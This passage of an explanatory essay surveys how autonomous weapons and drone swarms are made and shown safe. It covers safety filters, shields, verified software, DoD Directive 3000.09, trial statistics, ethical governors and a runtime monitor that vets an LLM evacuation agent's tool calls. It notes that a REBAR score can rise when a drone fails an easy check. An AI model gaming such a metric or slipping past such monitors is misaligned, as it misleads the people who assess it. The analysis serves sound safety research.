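An aeroplane has to keep moving, so its filter needs a manoeuvre other than stopping. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a level 180-degree turn. At each moment, the filter predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this turn immediately. The safety margin is the smallest margin along that path, provided that the aircraft also completes the turn safely.

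The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. An aircraft flying at 150 metres per second and banked at 60 degrees has a turning radius of about 1.3 kilometres. If it is heading straight for a protected zone, it must start to turn more than 1.3 kilometres away, because it takes time to roll into the bank.

The filter mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

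command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The number λ is close to zero when the margin is large and reaches one when the margin is zero. Suppose the pilot tries to roll towards the zone at 60 degrees per second and the backup would roll away at 20. The aircraft then rolls towards the zone at 40 degrees per second if λ is 0.25, and away from it at 12 if λ is 0.9. Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts with a positive margin stays within its limits, whatever the pilot attempts.

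Five flights of the X-62A tested the filter in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, the acceleration that presses a pilot into the seat. The aircraft stayed above an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and outside the forbidden airspace. Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 test points succeeded. At 95 per cent confidence, 14 successes alone are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 19 per cent, so most of the assurance has to come from the proof.

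That proof covers a simplified aircraft, which the researchers modelled as a single point flying without wind. In the g-force tests, the filter never commanded more than the 4 g limit, but the measured force exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modelled ones. This did no harm, and a slightly lower limit on the commands would have prevented it. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

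A learned agent could also violate the proof's assumption that the pilot's command does not jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. Many neural networks meet this condition, but the ACAS Xu system does not, because its advice changes suddenly. Engineers would have to smooth such commands before the filter received them.

The flight tests did not include avoiding other aircraft, which Singletary and colleagues leave to future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) studied this in simulation, where a neural network flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft and the filter had to produce the evasive manoeuvre.

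A real formation needs more assumptions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network flies as wingman to one other aircraft and a filter is meant to prevent collisions. The plan requires the lead aircraft to manoeuvre within reasonable limits and excludes hostile interference, and a safety pilot watches the wingman throughout. These precautions are sensible for a test, but an enemy would try to interfere and to force the lead aircraft past those limits, and an uncrewed wingman would have no safety pilot.

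### When every pair has a condition

Each of the 45 pairs among the ten drones adds a condition to the filter, and a command that satisfies one condition may violate another. Suppose drone 5 must brake by at least 3 metres per second squared to avoid drone 4 ahead, but by no more than 1 metre per second squared to avoid drone 6 behind. It can satisfy either condition alone, but not both. The proof for two drones relied on a permitted command always being available, so it does not carry over to three.

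Drone 6 could solve the problem by braking earlier. The drones therefore need a rule for dividing the work of avoiding a collision. *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation* (2023) addresses this need. A fixed rule might give each drone in a pair half of the braking, which is fair but unhelpful if one has a third drone close behind it and the other has free space around it.

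A group can also meet every condition and get nothing done. If two drones have to pass each other in a narrow valley, their filters may stop them 50 metres apart and leave them hovering until their batteries run low. This deadlock satisfies the separation constraint but violates the liveness property that the drones eventually finish their search. A rule that gives the lower-numbered drone priority would break the deadlock, if the other drone has room to move out of the way.

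Several researchers have tried to make group filters work without a central computer. *Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Nieto-Granda and Cortés, 2024) presents one such method, for robots that avoid obstacles and one another while keeping formation. The paper proves that the robots satisfy the constraints at all times and that their commands converge to the best ones the constraints allow. It also demonstrates the method in simulation and on a team of wheeled robots. The best permitted command may still be to wait, so the proof does not by itself rule out deadlock.

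In larger groups, each drone can consider just its neighbours instead of the whole group. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a group as safe exactly when the neighbourhood of every agent is safe. This works for keeping drones apart, because two drones on opposite sides of the search area cannot collide, but it doesn't work for the authorisation constraint, because those two drones could both hold an authorisation to attack.

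*GCBF+* (2024) uses the neighbourhood idea to prove a theorem for groups of any size. Its margin depends on a limited number of nearby agents and stays continuous as agents enter and leave sensor range. If one formula satisfies the barrier condition for all such neighbourhoods, the whole group stays safe. However, the method obtains the formula by training a neural network. Good results on training examples do not show that the network satisfies the condition everywhere, so someone has to verify this before the theorem applies.

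All these guarantees are easier to obtain if every agent cooperates. *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* (2021) allows some agents to be adversaries and gives a method by which the others can stay within a safe set, even though their computers take measurements only at intervals. Such a guarantee still requires limits on what the adversaries can do, because a fast enough pursuer can catch any drone.

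### Shields for agents that learn together

Some agents choose from a list of actions instead of setting a continuous speed or bank angle. In reinforcement learning, they try actions and gradually favour those that score well. Engineers can calculate in advance which actions could lead to a violation whatever the agent does next, and a filter called a shield blocks those actions. The shield also works during training, when a drone learning by trial and error would otherwise have to crash to learn to avoid crashing.

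*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) compared two shield designs. The centralised shield checks the joint action of all agents, which quickly becomes impractical because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. The factored design divides the states among several smaller shields, each responsible for only some of the agents at any step. Both designs kept the agents safe during learning without making the learned behaviour worse, and the factored design coped better with larger numbers of agents.

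Another design merges the shields of agents that come close to each other. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that these dynamic shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they do not guarantee safety indefinitely. In the example of the two head-on drones, a shield that checks two seconds ahead would let them hold their speed at a distance of 115 metres, because they could stay more than 50 metres apart for those two seconds. One second later they are 85 metres apart and need 45 metres to stop closing, so they will come within 40 metres of each other whatever the shield does.

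Engineers can also give each agent its own shield, which relies on guarantees about how the other agents will behave. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an earlier method requires a fixed order in which each agent relies only on those before it. This rules out two drones that each rely on the other to brake. The paper's method instead certifies sets of mutual guarantees, called contracts, before learning begins. The agents then learn which of the certified contracts gives the best results, and can choose only from those.

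Limited sensors make the task harder because an agent may not see what its neighbours are doing. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tested shields for this case in simulation. The best combinations of a learned policy and a shield reached many of their targets and had no collisions. A less well-designed shield gave a worse balance between safety and success. The collision result applies to those simulations, and a real drone would also need a model of its own motion accurate enough for the shield's calculations.

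### Verified software beneath the filter

Every proof about a filter assumes that the filter is running and that all commands pass through it. The proof no longer applies if an intruder can rewrite the filter's memory or send commands to the motors by another route. In 2012 DARPA began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to protect vehicles from such attacks with mathematically verified software.

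Kathleen Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers first developed their tools on a small four-rotor drone. Boeing specialists then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A red team of professional hackers tested both vehicles. According to DARPA, the team could take over both remotely at the start of the programme. At the end, it attacked the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board, and failed.

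Part of the protection came from a microkernel, a small verified program that keeps the other programs on a computer apart. In one flight, the attackers used rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick to compromise some subsystems, but they could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. Because the microkernel separates programs, engineers do not have to verify every program on board. A filter and a learned pilot could run in separate compartments, and the microkernel would stop the pilot from altering the filter.

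Darren Cofer, a Rockwell Collins researcher on the project, went further, saying that the team had proofs that attackers could not exploit its systems (quoted in Aviation Today, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017). Such proofs cover the kinds of attack specified in them. They do not help against a false satellite signal, which reaches the aircraft through its normal receiver.

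The proofs also don't show that the vehicle will do what its commander wants. If someone enters the wrong corner coordinates for the hospital, ten drones with verified software will run their filters without interference but keep out of the wrong area.

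## United States swarm trials: what field tests can show

A field trial tests a swarm under conditions that a proof leaves out, such as real radios, weather, human operators and manually entered coordinates. The United States tested several drone swarms in 2026, but Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, does not specify how many successful trials are enough.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

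The Department of Defense issued the first US policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If an operator has selected the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The directive requires verification and validation of the hardware and software of both kinds, as well as realistic tests that include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior".

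The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that failures are rare and have limited effects. The weapon must finish each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator.

The directive does not define sufficient confidence or set a maximum failure rate. It has an under secretary oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. In notes published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre (2023) observes that the earlier version expected these measures to "ensure" the same results, and he calls the new wording softer. The new wording is also more accurate, because no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work as intended.

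The directive states that minimising failure does not mean never engaging a target, so it does not require the lowest possible risk either. This rules out keeping every constraint by never launching the ten drones.

Any change to the weapon after the first operational tests requires enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. Testers must identify any new operating states (conditions the system can be in). The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order tests of each new state, or of the whole system if the ways it moves between states have changed.

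Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend a base against sudden attacks by engaging materiel targets such as missiles. A Patriot battery in automatic mode probably falls into the second group. The testing rules still apply to both kinds of exempt system. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and a legal provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notice of such waivers.

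The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, and its definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A swarm can therefore take part in trials before passing the second review.

Two Department of Defense documents add detail to the directive. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of autonomous systems. For the earlier, developmental stage, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous testing, deliberate attacks on the system and certification task by task, so a swarm might be certified to search but not to attack.

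### An update of uncertain status

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until early September, to issue it and required a review every year. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending in late July. Public reports don't make clear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the 2023 requirements may no longer apply in full.

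The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for this work to the White House. They are to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so some may remain secret.

### From OFFSET to Swarm Forge

DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme aimed to let small infantry units direct up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker studied the commander of one team's swarm during the final field exercise. They used an algorithm to combine five components of workload into one estimate. This estimate frequently exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions with about 100 robots.

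This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm, but not that the same person could authorise its attacks. If each of 100 armed drones sent a request for permission to attack every ten minutes, that person would have six seconds for each request and no time for anything else.

Replicator, the programme behind the drone boats that failed in 2025, aimed to deliver thousands of drones within about two years. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) pointed to immense technological and personnel challenges. Robertson (2025) reported in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* that the programme's future was in doubt by January 2025. Even if the programme had met its goal, a count of deliveries would not have shown how often the drones broke a constraint.

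A new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, continued part of this work. In January 2026 it helped launch a $100 million competition for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for a swarm. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases over six months, from software development to real-world tests. The later phases include finding and engaging targets. The article gives no pass mark, such as a maximum rate of misunderstood orders. A pass mark based only on misheard words would not catch software that transcribes "hold fire until I confirm" correctly and then treats silence as confirmation.

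Swarm Forge, run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, tests swarms with soldiers at events called Crucibles. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that the office chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for the second Crucible, scheduled for 22–26 June 2026 at Camp Blanding in Florida. The companies would either demonstrate their systems or observe, and all would receive contracts to continue.

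One of them, Auterion, also gave a demonstration on a farm in Maryland. According to RTVI, a Russian-language outlet that retold a Bloomberg report, an operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each of five drones a part of it. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, flew to the tank by themselves and hit its side one after another. In an earlier trial at a National Guard base in Florida, the company's drones destroyed three inflatable tanks.

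The Maryland demonstration tested navigation and coordination. Because the operator had chosen the target, the drones counted as semi-autonomous weapons under the directive's definition. The five drones did not have to tell a tank from an ambulance, and no abort order or jamming appears in the account.

Auterion's chief executive also says that drones with the company's software have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. This is far more experience than any trial could supply, but an analyst would also need the number of attempts and a reliable record of what each drone hit to estimate an error rate.

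The Pentagon does publish some results. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it named the top performers in the second "Gauntlet" of the program, from which it planned to buy about 60,000 small drones. A ranking shows which drones did best, but even the best may fail too often.

| Trial or programme | What public accounts provide | What a failure rate would also require |
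|---|---|---|
| OFFSET | A study of one commander's workload | A count of violated constraints per mission |
| Replicator | Goals for numbers and delivery | Results for each drone model and software version |
| Voice-command competition | Budget, phases and aims | A pass mark and the number of misread orders |
| Swarm Forge | Companies, dates and a few demonstrations | The number of attempts, with every failure |

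### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a swarm violates a constraint on a fraction p of its missions. The chance that N independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95 per cent confidence, we look for the p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when N is large the answer is close to 3/N.

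| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a swarm fails on fewer than one mission in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 300 days of flying at ten trials a day. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,700. Even a swarm that fails on only one mission in 1,000 would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one failure over 500 missions.

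If a shared software fault makes all the drones in a swarm fail together, 300 flights of a ten-drone swarm amount to only 300 trials, not 3,000. Auterion's five hits would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent if they were independent trials. But the five drones ran the same software and attacked the same tank minutes or seconds apart, so their hits are closer to a single trial.

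Competitions add a different problem, because the winner may just have been lucky. Suppose 25 companies each fly ten trials, and every company's swarm fails one trial in five on average. Each company has an 11 per cent chance of a clean record, but there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the 25 will have one. A buyer who then picks a company with a clean record has much weaker evidence of reliability than ten successes would normally provide. The buyer can correct for this by testing the winner again and counting only the new trials.

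### Ten conditions in six tests

Trials also have to cover different conditions. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 for each combination separately would take about three million trials without a failure.

Engineers can do much better if they assume that most faults depend on only one or two conditions. They then choose tests so that every pair of conditions occurs in all four possible ways: both present, both absent, and each present without the other. For ten conditions, six tests are enough:

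| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| False satellite signal | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Heavy rain | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Darkness | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Strong wind | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Loss of one drone | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian vehicles nearby | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
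| Friendly aircraft nearby | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Abort order | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed software versions | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All the conditions are absent in test 1, which covers the case where both conditions of a pair are absent. Each condition is present in a different set of three of the other five tests, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two sets share at least one test, because two separate sets would need six tests, so every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Since no two sets are the same, each condition in a pair also occurs without the other.

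Three conditions can combine in eight ways, so six tests cannot cover all the combinations of even one group of three. In this table, no test combines jamming, the loss of a drone and an abort order. This gap is dangerous if the lost drone was relaying the order to the others. Twelve well-chosen tests can cover all the combinations of every group of three, but some faults appear only when four or more conditions combine.

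A plan like this finds faults that occur every time certain conditions are present. It is much less useful for finding faults that depend on timing. If a lost message causes a problem in one mission out of 100, a single test with jamming will probably miss the problem. The plan also treats jamming as either present or absent, whereas a real jammer can vary its power, position and timing.

### When old results stop applying

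The 3/N limit applies to future missions only if they resemble the trials. A software update can make earlier trials unrepresentative, because they tested a different program. A team that updated its swarm every two weeks would need more than 200 trials a day without a violation to show that each version's violation rate was below one in 1,000 before replacing it.

Testers can reuse some old results if they can show that an update does not affect the part those results cover. If an update changes only the search planner, and separate software controls weapon release, earlier tests of weapon release may still count. This is harder to show for a neural network, because retraining can change all its weights. The directive's instruction to identify new operating states also suits hand-written rules better, since a retrained network may behave differently without entering a state that engineers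 would recognise as new.

A September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems shows how a department in a hurry might decide when to repeat a safety review. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplication, but someone has to decide whether a change is material, often without the tests that would show whether it is.

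Adding drones, like changing the software, can mean that earlier trial results no longer apply. If every drone sends its position to every other drone once a second, ten drones send 90 messages a second and twenty send 380. A radio channel that carries 200 messages a second would be sufficient in every trial with ten drones but would fail with twenty. Some failures also require a minimum number of drones. For example, a swarm needs at least four to split into two pairs.

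An enemy can make a swarm fail more often than it did in trials, without changing the swarm itself. Suppose the swarm fails in one situation out of 1,000. Trials that draw situations at random will show a failure rate of about one in 1,000, but an enemy who discovers the bad situation and can recreate it will make the swarm fail every time they do so. The directive asks for tests against adaptive adversaries, and a red team that searches for such situations is more useful for this than thousands of random flights. If the red team finds nothing in a month, that shows only that any weakness was too hard for that team to find in that time.

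Old trials also show less if the human role changes. RTVI reports that a person must currently confirm any target chosen by Auterion's software. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If the human check were removed, earlier trials in which a person caught the software's mistakes would overstate the reliability of the software alone, unless testers had recorded every mistake the person corrected.

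### Who runs the tests

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to evaluate weapons independently of the services that buy them. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees test standards for autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes and can order retests after changes.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible because the services run their own tests, but an independent office exists largely to check their results. Autonomous weapons that change every few weeks also need more retesting than tanks do.

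An October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, suggests that other oversight is also limited. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to represent all 300. Without monitoring, nobody will notice when conditions no longer match those in the trials. The division that manages education on the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

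On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target date of 1 October 2027 and an interim team called Project Agincourt. Hegseth argued that war is changing faster than the process to support it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. If testing is slow, soldiers may have to fight without a weapon that works, or with an older one that is worse.

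The testing arrangements are not yet settled. In July, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* links that office with developmental testing, and a separate task force with operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. If the same organisation must deploy drones quickly and decide whether they are ready, it will have a strong reason to accept weak evidence that they are.

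A memo of 30 November set the next deadlines for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). They cover guidance to the forces, career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander by 7 January 2027. None of the reported milestones concerns test criteria. The command may not get the legislation it wants, since Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as weak.

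### Anthropic and the Pentagon on reliability

In early 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, made public the question of how reliable AI must be before it controls weapons. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence.

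The Pentagon rejected the restriction, insisting that it could use commercial AI regardless of the manufacturer's guidelines as long as it followed US law, The Decoder reports. That argument concerns who decides how the models are used and doesn't address whether they are reliable. Some defence officials seem to share part of Anthropic's concern. Several told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, not control how drones behave.

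As reported, neither side based its position on a measured failure rate. To test Amodei's claim, they would first have to agree on a task, a definition of failure and an acceptable failure rate. If they chose one wrongful attack in 1,000 missions, they would need about 3,000 trials with no wrongful attacks, all using the same version of the model. Anthropic would probably release a new version before the trials ended.

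## Law and orders as checkable rules: a monitored evacuation agent

Testers can count violations of a constraint only after someone specifies it, and the law of armed conflict is hard to specify. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Engineers have tried to turn both rules into software since at least 2009.

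### The ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor" for a simulated armed drone. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within limits. The program sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It resembles the safety filters on aircraft, except that its limits come from law and orders instead of physics.

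Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and has a logical formula that says when it applies. For example, one prohibition applies when this is true:

target identified ∧ target near a cultural landmark

Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Orders for a particular mission go into a separate memory and can include obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor allows an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so the drone may not attack even a lawful target without an order that covers it.

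The governor then deals with proportionality. It searches through the available weapons and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. A table sets how much harm is acceptable, depending on how important the target is:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
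| 5 (highest) | High |

In one simulated mission, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The target had a necessity of 2, which allows low collateral damage, so the governor permitted the attack.

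Both decisions follow correctly from the rules. The difficult judgements came earlier, when someone gave the convoy a necessity of 2 instead of 1 and decided that the deaths of a taxi's occupants count as "low" damage. With a necessity of 1, the governor would have forbidden the same attack. Arkin's team described the values in the table as purely hypothetical, and officers and lawyers would have to agree on every entry in a real one.

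The governor also depends on other software to identify the target, which Arkin's team acknowledged as a major assumption. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they cannot understand subtle clues to people's intentions. The governor's formulas cannot determine, for example, whether a man running towards a checkpoint is attacking it or fleeing from someone else.

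This objection is much stronger against using the governor to permit attacks than against using it to block them. A rule that forbids bombing near any hospital on the map can save lives even if the drone is poor at recognising combatants. But the fact that no rule forbids an attack is weak evidence that the attack is lawful.

### Three ways to weigh proportionality

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, show how much can depend on a single number. They consider an autonomous weapon in two invented scenarios, each scored for force protection (roughly, the military advantage of attacking) and proportionality. The first scores 15 and 4, and the second 8 and 10. A computer decides which scenario suits the weapon better by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results.

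The researchers compared three ways of calculating the weights from simulation results:

| Basis of the weights | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the variation in each score is spread across the scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| How far the simulation differs from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
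| How informative each score is compared with the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The first and third methods rank the first scenario higher, and the second method ranks the other higher. The ranking reverses once proportionality has more than about 54 per cent of the weight, even though the situations are the same. The weight of 0.93 arose because the simulation differed most from the expert's expectations on that criterion, so it doesn't show how important the expert considered proportionality.

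Akay and colleagues conclude that the calculation has to include human judgement. They also assume that an acceptable measure of proportionality is already available, and leave finding one to future work.

Some critics reject the whole effort. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) argues that responsibility in war remains human. She would ask whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of how to make weapons comply with the law. A more accurate governor would not answer her objection, because a weapon that obeys every rule can still make war more likely.

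### What ASIMOV has produced

DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for work on measuring such behaviour under its Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme. The contractors develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page states that the programme does not develop autonomous systems itself. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

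The programme has two phases and lasts 24 months, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. DARPA promised that the work would be public but does not appear to have published overall results. Two papers probably come from the programme, though neither names it. One is the study by Akay and colleagues. ASU News reports in *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) that their university holds an ASIMOV contract with Arizona State University.

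DARPA funded *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), and several of its authors work for Kitware, an ASIMOV contractor, or for Duality. *Duality AI Partners with Two Teams, CoVar and Kitware, on DARPA Program* (Military Embedded Systems, 2025) names Duality as Kitware's partner. *REBAR* starts from five principles that the Pentagon applies to AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down into 135 observations that a computer can mark as passed or failed in a simulation, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle in at least half of the relevant camera frames.

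Each observation also has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. The easiest condition sets the difficulty, so a drone gets little credit for finding a vehicle in thick fog if it was flying very low. A run's overall score is the lowest difficulty among the observations the drone passed. A separate confidence figure gives the share of observations it passed.

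Under this way of scoring, a drone can get a higher score by failing an observation. Suppose three observations have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes all three scores 30, with 100 per cent confidence. If it fails the easiest one, that observation drops out, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67 per cent. A buyer who compared only the scores would prefer the drone that failed an observation to one that passed all three.

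In the first trial, a simulated drone searched for military targets such as a mobile radar in 215 different set-ups. It classified enemies and bystanders well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians when it should not have, even in the easier set-ups. Diller and colleagues concluded that the drone should not operate where bystanders are likely.

For the civilian-objects constraint, this finding may be more useful than a score because it shows that better image recognition alone would not have made the drone safe. The drone could recognise bystanders but did not take them into account. The trial covered only one drone in simulation, and the researchers note that they cannot test some things this way, such as whether a physical kill switch works.

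### Splitting a clause into three parts

Some rules for staff work behind the front are easier to check than proportionality. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that helps plan medical evacuations. It reads requests, chooses landing zones, asks for clearances and shares casualty records with hospitals. It does all this through tool calls, which are requests to other software.

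The researchers placed a runtime monitor between the agent and its tools instead of trying to verify the language model. The monitor is a program that checks each proposed action against rules and can refuse it before it takes effect. This suits armed forces that buy models from a supplier, because they cannot retrain the model themselves and may receive a new version at any time.

One of the agent's standing orders bars aircraft with the protective medical marking from carrying anything outside their medical function. It also allows the agent to share casualty records only with approved facilities, and only when it has authority for that casualty. Finally, it requires urgent casualties to be evacuated within an hour. The researchers split such clauses into spatial, temporal and textual parts, each with its own monitor.

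The spatial monitor uses a map of both places and computer systems. Links between places have lengths in kilometres. Links between computer systems have a length of 0 if both belong to the same record-sharing group, and 1 if a record would cross into another group. The monitor can then use the same search, for the shortest permitted path, to check whether a landing zone is too close to a threat and whether a record could reach a forbidden computer.

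Suppose a rule requires landing zones to be at least four kilometres from an enemy position unless the terrain hides them. A zone three kilometres away across open ground breaks the rule, but one 2.5 kilometres away behind a hill satisfies it, even though a check of distance alone would reject both.

The temporal monitor checks what happened earlier, and how long ago. In the tests, the rule for launching an aircraft included this condition:

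launch → (clearance in the last 6 hours ∧ launch authority in the last 6 hours)

If the casualty is urgent, the casualty report must also be less than an hour old. The monitor tracks people individually, so authority to share one casualty's record does not allow the agent to share another's.

The textual monitor examines free text, such as the notes on a cargo manifest. It also flags records that contain medical information for the other two monitors. To identify them, it uses a record's official marking if there is one and otherwise searches for words from a fixed list.

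A single temporal formula could not replace all three monitors. In the logic the researchers used, each formula can describe paths only up to some maximum number of links, and a record might reach a forbidden computer through a longer chain. Engineers could list every path in advance on a small, fixed network, but the list would be out of date once an agent opened a new channel.

### Four verdicts and a trial run

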